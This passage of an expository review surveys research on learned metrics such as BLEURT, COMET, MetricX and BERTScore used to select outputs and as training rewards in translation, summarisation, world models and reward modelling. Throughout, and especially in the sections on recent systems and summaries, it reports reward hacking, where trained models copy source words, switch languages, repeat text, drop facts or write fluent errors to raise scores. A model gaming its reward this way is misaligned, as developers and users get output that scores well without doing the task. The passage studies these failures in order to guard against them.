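| BLEURT v0.1 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| BLEURT v0.2 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Human translation | 0.39 | 0.45 |

This is the best evidence in favour of optimising for BLEURT. Optimising for either version significantly reduced errors in German, including errors of meaning. With v0.2, major mistranslations fell from 70 to 58, omissions from 18 to 7, and words that didn't suit the context from 151 to 98. But BLEU also dropped from 34.3 to 25.4, so a researcher who relied on it would have rejected the better translations.

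Selecting translations with YiSi, which matches contextual embeddings much as BERTScore does, gave worse results than beam search into German and slightly better ones into English. Freitag and colleagues explain that an overlap-based score favours the most common wording, which is most likely to match any given reference. The translations selected with YiSi were indeed about as probable as those from beam search, while those selected with BLEURT were much less probable.

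The benefit depended on the translation system. With a smaller one, choosing translations by BLEURT v0.2 raised the average BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 (out of 100), but professional translators rated the results lower, at 3.55 out of 6 against 4.31 for beam search. With the larger system, the translators' ratings had risen from 4.47 to 4.67. The smaller system presumably produced more of the bad translations that BLEURT overrates. Choosing by two versions of COMET-QE gave worse results than beam search even with the larger system. The chosen translations were rated 4.05 and 3.44, and some had nothing to do with the source.

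### Wrong years and misspelt presidents

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used the same procedure to find out which errors COMET misses. They used COMET to select from 100 translations of each sentence between German and English. One selected translation had a musician leaving a band in 1980 instead of 1970, and another misspelled the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". COMET often selected such translations even though most of the others had the right number or name.

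Amrhein and Sennrich checked by hand every number that their software flagged. In translations selected with BLEU, 4.4% of all numbers were wrong, compared with 4.6% for the character-matching metric chrF++ and 7.2% and 16.6% for the two versions of COMET. Amrhein and Sennrich also report occasional reversals of polarity, the error that matters most here, but they didn't count them.

To measure COMET's sensitivity directly, they changed one detail at a time in a human translation. The score fell by an average of 0.037 when they changed a number, 0.068 when they changed a name and 0.232 when they changed an ordinary noun. With human references in place of the 100 translations, the losses were larger, at 0.068, 0.123 and 0.360, but the order stayed the same. BLEU and chrF++ scores fell more for numbers and names than for ordinary nouns.

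In an earlier evaluation, COMET had mostly scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich point out that real candidates rarely differ in only one way. When every candidate has some flaw, a wrong year lowers the score so little that a translation containing it can still score highest because of its phrasing.

They then retrained COMET on about 61,000 additional translations with altered numbers and names, each with a lower target score. The retrained version missed fewer errors, but still more than BLEU and chrF++ did. A single swapped digit remained especially hard to detect. They suspect that the underlying language model gives different numbers very similar vectors, and that this is hard to undo with later training.

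These results are for COMET, and Amrhein and Sennrich don't claim that they hold for other metrics. BLEURT-20 penalises wrong numbers only slightly in DEMETR, so using BLEURT to choose translations would probably have a similar outcome, but Freitag and colleagues didn't report number errors separately.

### Fluent but less accurate

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) later found much less benefit with a stronger translator, Gemini 1.0 Pro. The model wrote 128 translations of each sentence, and professional raters marked the errors in those selected using various trained metrics. The study compared these with translations from greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most probable next word each time. It covered 400 passages in each of six language pairs, but only one rater judged each passage.

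Choosing translations by a single trained metric didn't generally improve on greedy decoding. Accuracy fell in most language pairs, while fluency improved in languages with plenty of training data. In Chinese–English user reviews, for example, choosing by MetricX cut the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36.

In one passage, a customer asks whether an order has shipped. The Chinese reply says not yet, but it can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET, a larger relative of COMET, both gave their best score to a translation that says the item is out of stock. The rater penalised that translation 10 points for inaccuracy. MetricX, on which lower scores are better, gave it 0.26 and the accurate greedy translation 0.66.

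Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the gains in earlier studies came mostly from fluency and style. Gemini already writes fluently, so the metric's remaining effect is to favour smooth translations with errors it does not detect. When MetricX compares translations only with each other, it also does not use the source, so a translation with a fluent mistake that many of the others share will score well.

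Combining metrics also helped. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the translations by each of several metrics, some trained and some based on overlap, and chose the translation with the best average rank. This method did best overall in their human evaluation and was significantly better than greedy decoding. In the shipping example, COMET and CometKiwi, a related metric that needs no reference translation, gave the out-of-stock translation low scores, so the combined ranking did not select it.

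### Rewards in recent systems

Developers now often train translation models on learned metrics, and most combine several rewards. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that combines XCOMET, scores from a large language model, and the share of key terms that the translation has in common with the reference. The reward also penalises repetition because the models tended to repeat themselves late in training, which could lead to collapse. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) also describes an ensemble, including MetricX, a model that marks individual errors, and a model that judges how natural the text sounds.

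Translation systems trained on a learned metric alone can still learn to exploit it. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that training on COMET or CometKiwi raised the reward while BLEU fell quickly, as the system began to produce vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. Better translations can also lower BLEU, so the fall alone is weak evidence, but copied source words are plainly an error. The remedy was a reward that combined COMET with BLEU.

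Liu, Ouyang and colleagues wanted to train on 101 languages without human translations, so they needed a metric that scores a translation against the source alone. They show four faulty outputs for an English sentence about safety in gymnastics that was to be translated into Chinese. One repeats itself, one is in Korean, one rewords the English, and one adds a clause about athletes not having to worry. MetricX scored all four between −2.05 and −3.08, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). Training on such a score led systems to repeat the source sentence for some languages.

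Their reward therefore adds two checks:

$$r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong} \\ r_{\text{MetricX}} + 20 \, r_{\text{align}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score $r_{\text{align}}$ uses embeddings to match words in the source with words in the translation, then combines the share of matched words on each side into an F1. It works much like BERTScore across two languages, so a matching score is being used to limit the errors of a trained one. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues report large gains over an earlier multilingual model. The alignment score penalises missing and added words, but it may still match a wrong number with the right one, so it is probably less effective against minimal-edit errors.

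Adding a second reward can also backfire. *MO-GRPO* (2025) combined BLEURT with another score for English–Chinese translation. Under ordinary GRPO, the system learned to exploit the other score, and the share of its outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. A version of GRPO that balances the two rewards reduced the share to 5.6%.

Newer reward models do not solve the problem by themselves either. *GRRM* (2026) presents one that outperformed BLEURT on most benchmarks. An alternative reward model in the same experiments failed severely, especially on translation out of English, which the paper attributes to reward hacking, where a system learns to raise its reward without doing the task better.

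### Evaluating a system that a metric has shaped

Optimising for a metric makes that metric less useful for measuring the result. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. At the 2024 translation contest, one system used COMET to choose its output. It came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

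Pombal and colleagues found that the usual advice, to evaluate a system with a different metric from the one it was optimised for, often fails. Trained metrics learn from similar data with similar networks, so they share some errors. Kovacs and colleagues had already seen this when several trained metrics gave high marks to translations that people rated worse than those from greedy decoding.

Average scores can hide where the distortion occurs. When COMET was used to choose among English–Chinese translations, COMET and chrF scores still moved in the same direction for around 63% of them. In roughly a third of cases they moved in opposite directions, mostly with COMET rising and chrF falling, although chrF isn't a neutral standard either.

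Pombal and colleagues propose a correction. They train a model to predict COMET's score from the scores of other metrics, using translations chosen without COMET. They then use the predicted score in place of the real one for the system that COMET influenced. This raised agreement with human rankings only slightly, from 0.8277 to 0.8278 over all comparisons with that system, and from 0.678 to 0.685 over comparisons among the strongest systems.

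In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking for the 2025 contest might favour systems that use metrics to choose their output. For the official evaluation, the organisers relied on judgements from professional annotators instead, as Kocmi (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

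## Similarity and entailment rewards for summaries, reports and language models

Good outputs for the same input can differ much more in other tasks than in translation. Two good summaries of an article may include different facts, and two good answers to a question may share almost no phrases. A reward that counts matching words gives many of these outputs low scores, so researchers tried rewards based on embeddings instead.

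### Early similarity rewards

Clark, Celikyilmaz and Smith (2019) trained a summariser using their metric, *Sentence Mover's Similarity*, as the reward. The metric represents each text as a set of sentence vectors, gives longer sentences more weight, and computes the minimum total distance needed to move the weight of one set onto the other. In both automatic and human evaluation, the summaries scored better than those of a summariser trained on ROUGE. But each sentence vector is an average of word vectors, so replacing one word in a long sentence with its opposite barely changes the vector.

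Jin and Gildea (2022), in *Rewarding Semantic Similarity under Optimized Alignments for AMR-to-Text Generation*, studied systems that generate sentences from graphs recording who did what to whom. They found that BERTScore can give a candidate sentence too much credit, because its greedy matching allows several candidate words to match the same reference word. This fault matters more in training than in evaluation.

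Suppose the reference is "the dog chased the cat" and the candidate is "the dog chased the dog". Each word has a fixed vector, and "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.7. Every candidate word has an exact match in the reference, so precision is 1. Recall is 0.94 because "cat" is the only reference word without an exact match, and F1 is 0.97. If each reference word can be used only once, the second "dog" has to be matched with "cat", and F1 falls to 0.94.

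Jin and Gildea replaced the greedy matches with optimised ones of this kind. Their discrete version consistently outperformed both ordinary training and a BLEU reward. It addresses repetition, which had troubled earlier similarity rewards, but it can't detect when one word reverses the meaning. The contradiction in the earlier ten-word example would still score 0.96, because each of its words already has a separate match.

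### Entailment as part of the reward

In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2021) include entailment among the rewards used to train a system that writes reports from chest X-rays. BERTScore rewards general similarity to the radiologist's report. An entity reward checks that the two reports mention the same clinical terms, but reports can share terms even when one affirms a finding and the other denies it. A further reward therefore uses an NLI model to check that the statements about those terms are consistent with the radiologist's report.

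The F1 score for clinical findings extracted from the reports rose by 22.1 points, a relative gain of 63.9%, which implies a rise from about 35 to 57. This score reflects many contradictions because it depends on which conditions a report says the patient has. Human evaluators also found the reports more complete and consistent than those of the baselines. The 22.1-point gain comes from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the entailment reward contributed.

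In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded summaries that the source article entails. This reward requires no reference summary. In both automatic and human evaluations, the resulting summaries were more faithful to the article, more concise and better focused on what mattered.

A summariser can raise this reward merely by saying less. If each claim in a summary has an independent 95% chance of following from the article, a one-claim summary is fully supported 95% of the time, but a five-claim summary only 77% of the time. Copying a sentence from the article is even safer, because a text entails its own sentences. Roit and colleagues examined both less informative summaries and more copying as trade-offs against consistency.

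A similarity reward penalises a summary that leaves out most of the reference, but it hardly penalises a reversed claim. An entailment reward has the opposite weakness. Combining the two, as Miura and colleagues did, partly corrects both weaknesses.

### Preference training on BERTScore alone

Most of these experiments change BERTScore or mix it with other signals, so they don't show what it does by itself. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested it alone in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. In their task, a language model reads a text of up to 64 tokens, and a second model, the inverter, tries to reconstruct the text using only one vector, the first model's internal state at the last token.

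A third model then answers two questions using only the reconstruction. One asks for the gist of the original, and the other asks for a detail, such as an awards ceremony's number in its series. A judge compares each answer with the original text and scores it from 0 to 4, and Zhao and colleagues divide that score by 4. The judge is instructed to give 0 for a contradiction or a wrong name, date or place, so the test penalises false statements only if one of the two questions asks about them.

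The inverter first learned by ordinary prediction of the original text. It then wrote eight reconstructions of each training text, and the reward under test picked the best one, $z^+$, and the worst, $z^-$. Further training used direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(z^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+ \mid h)} - \log \frac{\pi(z^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^- \mid h)}\right]\right)$$

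averaged over all pairs. Here $h$ is the vector, $\pi$ the probability that the inverter gives a text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability before this stage of training, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls when the better text becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

The table gives the results on 1,560 new texts.

| Reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
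| None (before preference training) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Answers to gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Answers to detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore had practically no effect, even on BERTScore, apart from removing the few outputs that repeated themselves heavily. The small drop of 0.007 in gist is probably noise, because the gain in gist varied with a standard deviation of 0.010 when Zhao and colleagues repeated their main training recipe with five random seeds. So, unlike in the hotel review, the system wasn't exploiting a faulty reward.

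In the last two rows, rewarding correct answers improved the reconstructions by the judge's standard but lowered BERTScore by 0.06 to 0.08, so a researcher choosing inverters by BERTScore would have discarded the better ones. The BERTScore in this experiment used vectors from a model fine-tuned on NLI data, but that evidently wasn't enough to make the score reflect the text's meaning.

The comparison favours the question-answering rewards, because the same model supplied the reward and graded the final test. However, the BERTScore reward had the same advantage when BERTScore was the test metric, and did not benefit from it.

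Question-answering rewards had costs of their own. Zhao and colleagues also measured how many proper nouns and numbers survived, using an F1 score over the two sets of words. If the original contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London", one word matches and the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1}{3 + 2} = 0.4$$

Training on gist lowered the name-and-number score from 0.232 to 0.201, and training on detail lowered it to 0.219. The final recipe therefore gives that score a weight of 0.3. With this weighting, it recovered to 0.228, and the gist and detail scores stayed well above their starting points, at 0.334 and 0.403.

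Repeating the training had larger side effects. When Llama 3.1 8B both produced the vectors and inverted them, four rounds raised gist from 0.415 to 0.593 and detail from 0.500 to 0.624. But the average reconstruction grew from 27 words to 49, and the share of reconstructions with heavy repetition rose from under 1% to 28%.

On one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text absent from the training data, the same four rounds improved recovery of the patient's main complaint. But accuracy on the patient's sex dropped from 96% to 70%, which the question-answering model achieved with no text. Accuracy on age, counting answers within two years as correct, fell from 49% to 27%. Few of the questions used to compute the reward were about sex or age, so summaries earned little reward for preserving them.

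### A shop page without the product

A text-based world model is a language model that simulates an environment. An AI agent types an action, such as a search in an online shop, and the world model writes the page that the shop would return. Developers can test agents this way without running the real shop. The usual training goal is to make the predicted page look like the real one, but *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong.

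In one test, 100 observations were edited in two ways. One edit removed irrelevant items and left the agent's next step possible. The other removed the one thing the agent needed, such as the product it was about to click on. BERTScore was higher for the version without the needed item (0.974) than for the version that kept it (0.859) or one whose contents were merely shuffled (0.953). The F1 over shared words was also higher for the version without the needed item (0.961 against 0.803), as was GPT-4o's score when it compared the two texts without being given the agent's next action (0.824 against 0.466).

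This is partly because removing several irrelevant products deletes more words than removing one relevant product, so the comparison doesn't control for overlap. That is still a problem when the metric is used as a reward, because predicted pages will vary in the same way. Omitting the relevant product need not contradict anything else on the page, but it removes the one conclusion that matters to the agent, that the product is there to buy.

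Huang and colleagues propose a reward based on that conclusion. They take a recorded session in which the agent's next action $a^*$ is known. A fixed language model, the reference agent, computes how probable $a^*$ is after the real page $s$ and after the predicted page $\hat{s}$, given the history $h$:

$$R = -\left| \bar{\ell}(a^* \mid h, \hat{s}) - \bar{\ell}(a^* \mid h, s) \right|$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token of the action. Training uses $\exp(R)$, which lies between 0 and 1. If the action has an average log-probability of −0.2 after the real page and −2.5 after a page without the product, the reward is $\exp(-2.3)$, or 0.10. The absolute value also penalises pages that make the right action too obvious, which would make weak agents look better than they are. On the two edits, this score came to 0.763 for the missing irrelevant items and 0.100 for the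 missing target.

They then trained world models with GRPO on different rewards. The results concern word overlap and exact matching, because BERTScore was not among the rewards. They evaluated the models by taking the shopping tasks that an agent solves in the real environment and measuring the share that stay solved when the agent works inside the world model and its actions are then replayed in the real shop.

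| Agent | No further training | Word F1 | Exact match | Next action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.455 | 0.424 | 0.394 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.816 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.740 |

The next-action reward came first or tied for first in every row, and in all twelve other combinations of agent, environment and base model. But individual rows are based on few tasks. Qwen3-8B solved only 29 of the 200 tasks in the real shop, so its scores of 0.310, 0.345 and 0.483 correspond to 9, 10 and 14 tasks. Huang and colleagues also trained each world model only once.

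The size of the gain also depended on the reference agent. Qwen3-8B's score rose to 0.483 when it was its own reference agent, but was 0.345 with Ministral as the reference and 0.379 with Llama. For two of the other agents, Ministral was a better reference than Qwen3-8B, so the approach doesn't depend on using the same model in both roles.

The next-action reward is a narrow test of meaning. It checks only one consequence of a page, so it would miss a false price on another product if that price didn't affect the recorded action. The experiment didn't count contradictions directly, but it found that a reward tied to one important inference led to more solved tasks than rewards tied to wording.

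### Comparing one instruction with another

The method in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) requires a similarity score for very short texts. A small language model reads a response without the instruction that prompted it and guesses the instruction. The reward is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction. An off-topic answer should lead to the wrong guess and get a low reward.

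They tested nine similarity scores on a benchmark where the reward must pick the best of four responses, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The figures are averages over four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

| Similarity score | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| F1 over shared words | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| Larger language model (Qwen3-32B) | 31.8% |
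| Cosine of RoBERTa embeddings | 27.7% |
| The small model itself | 21.0% |

(The two scores left out are a mixture of BLEU and ROUGE-L, at 35.3%, and Qwen3-8B as judge, at 27.3%.)

Word F1 did best, and Wang, Brahman and colleagues suggest why. Instructions are short, and a name or a date can change everything. They give "New York City" and "Los Angeles" as a pair that embeddings place close together although the two are entirely different, without reporting a measured score for it. Another example is "List three causes of the French Revolution" against "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes". These share a topic but ask for different things. After removing articles, as the method does, they have 6 and 9 words and share 4, so F1 is

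$$\frac{2 \times 4}{6 + 9} = 0.53$$

Word F1's lead over BERTScore is slim. BERTScore was slightly ahead with one of the four models, and accuracy with word F1 typically varied by about 2 points from run to run. The poor result for RoBERTa embeddings is probably weak evidence about modern sentence encoders, which get extra training for sentence similarity that RoBERTa lacks.

Word F1 isn't sensitive to meaning either. Adding "Do not" to the front of the instruction "Include personal names in the summary" gives a score of 0.83, while the paraphrase "Mention people by name when you summarise" scores 0 because it shares no exact word with the original. Word F1's success on this benchmark must come from the errors the benchmark contains.

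The results by category fit that reading. Across 13 small models, the method with word F1 was right 59.6% of the time in the category for staying on topic, but only 27.9% of the time in the one for factual accuracy, barely above chance. A response with a wrong fact usually still shows which question it was answering. Wang, Brahman and colleagues give an exception, in which answering "pandas" to a question about the animal that symbolises the United States could lead the model to guess a question about China.

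Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the word-F1 version raised its average over five benchmarks from 62.3 to 64.9, compared with 64.1 when the same small model graded the responses directly. The benchmarks cover reasoning, mathematics, science questions and instruction following. No model was trained with BERTScore in place of word F1, so the two can be compared only on how they rank responses.

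A related experiment gets better results from language models by having them compare texts point by point. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to critique two responses and then choose the better one. A model can choose correctly for bad reasons, so they also reward it when its critique resembles a human-written one. A language model extracts the main arguments from both critiques and computes an F1 score from the matches.

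On 49 hand-labelled critiques, GPT-5 mini correctly identified sound and unsound critiques in 86% of cases with this method, compared with 49% when asked directly whether the critique was correct. Adding the reward in training also improved the choices. Rewarding recall alone tended to lead to reward hacking, presumably because a critique can raise its recall by listing every conceivable fault. Matching arguments one by one should also count a reversed claim as a mismatch, which a single cosine similarity may miss, but the 49 critiques don't test this separately.

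### Tibetan headlines and translations

The strongest case for using embeddings as a reward comes from Tibetan, a language with little training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained Qwen3-4B to write Tibetan headlines and to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. Ordinary training on a small, narrow collection of text tends to damage a model's existing abilities. They expected a reward for meaning to do less damage because it accepts many wordings.

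After brief ordinary training on 5,000 examples, the model learned by GRPO from the cosine $s$ between the sentence embeddings of its output and the reference:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is roughly the similarity that the model had already reached, so only improvements receive a similarity reward. The total reward is $1.5 R_{\text{sim}}$ plus 1 if the output is in a single language. Without the language check, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, since a multilingual encoder can give mixed text a good score.

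The reward raised similarity in translation from 0.559 to 0.716, and BLEU rose from 0.395 to 0.452. The table compares the result with ordinary training on all the data. GPT-5.2 was the judge. The last row gives the average score on a Chinese reading test, which shows how much the model had forgotten.

| | Translation, embedding reward | Translation, ordinary training | Headlines, embedding reward | Headlines, ordinary training |
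| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU or ROUGE-L | 0.4519 | 0.6006 | 0.2530 | 0.3095 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.7164 | 0.8282 | 0.6404 | 0.6499 |
| Preferred by the judge | 33.5% | 59.2% | 51.2% | 35.1% |
| Chinese reading test | 46.97 | 41.82 | 45.10 | 44.20 |

For headlines, the judge clearly preferred the model trained on embeddings, although its wording was further from the references. Advocates of embedding rewards would hope for this result, since a news story has many good headlines. For translation, ordinary training did better by a wide margin, and it even reached a higher embedding similarity than the model trained to maximise that similarity. The embedding reward's advantage in translation was that the model forgot less Chinese.

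It isn't clear that the embeddings caused that. Reinforcement learning used one-fortieth the learning rate of ordinary training and made one pass over the data instead of three, so the model had less opportunity to forget. The fairest comparison would be a model trained with a BLEU reward and the same settings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did train one for translation, and it reached a similarity of 0.638, against 0.716 for the model trained with the embedding reward, but that measure favours the model trained on it.

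All of these measures concern similarity or overall preference, and none isolates contradictions. The encoder may miss them because it was trained on pairs of translations, with other sentences from the same batch as counterexamples. Such a batch will rarely contain both a sentence and its denial, so training did little to separate their embeddings. A headline that reversed the story's meaning would have counted against the model only if the judge noticed the error.

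### Rewards for open-ended answers

Rewarding similarity to a reference can work well without embeddings. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewarded language models for a high BLEU score against good reference answers to general instructions. Before training, they found that BLEU agreed with human preferences about as well as strong reward models did. They then trained on difficult instructions with GRPO. The results were competitive with training on a reward model across four benchmarks and three base models, and human raters judged the outputs about equally good.

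*BLEUBERI* also reports that the outputs were more factually grounded than those of competing methods. Factual grounding is closer to a test of inferential meaning than a preference score is, although answers that are better grounded on average can still contain the occasional reversed claim. The quality of the references may explain much of the result. If a strong model wrote them, a system that learns to match their wording also picks up many of their facts, even though BLEU doesn't distinguish the words that carry those facts from the rest.

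*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) supports learned scores over plain similarity. It introduces PrefBERT, a small model trained on human ratings of long answers, much as BLEURT was trained on ratings of translations. People preferred answers from models trained with PrefBERT as the GRPO reward to answers from models trained with ROUGE-L or BERTScore. The evaluation also used language-model judges. Because the ratings concern overall quality, the comparison shows that BERTScore is a weaker guide than PrefBERT to what people like in a long answer, but it doesn't show whether contradictions contributed to the difference.

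Most recent systems that use BERTScore as a reward combine it with other rewards. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a model to generate a character's next line from a film clip. The model first describes the clip, then writes its reasoning, then the line. BERTScore compares this line with the reference line in the dataset. Other rewards are based on the format, how well the description matches the video, and how much the description and reasoning raise the probability of the reference line.

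A language model rated the trained model's output for visual grounding, fit with the character and the situation, and naturalness. The ratings averaged 73.1 out of 100 when the format and BERTScore rewards had weights of 1 and the other two rewards had weights of 0.8. Scores for grounding and fit were similar when all the weights were 1. Raising only BERTScore's weight from 1 to 1.2 lowered every rating, and the average fell to 70.3, close to the 69.8 of a version without reinforcement learning. Wang, Shi and colleagues attribute this to the model matching surface features of the reference line at the expense of the scene.

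The explanation is plausible, since a character could say many different things at any moment and the dataset records only one of them. But a drop of that size from a change of one-fifth in a single weight is surprising, and the main results come from single training runs, so some of the drop may be due to chance. All the reported variants include BERTScore, so they don't show whether the model would have done better or worse without it.
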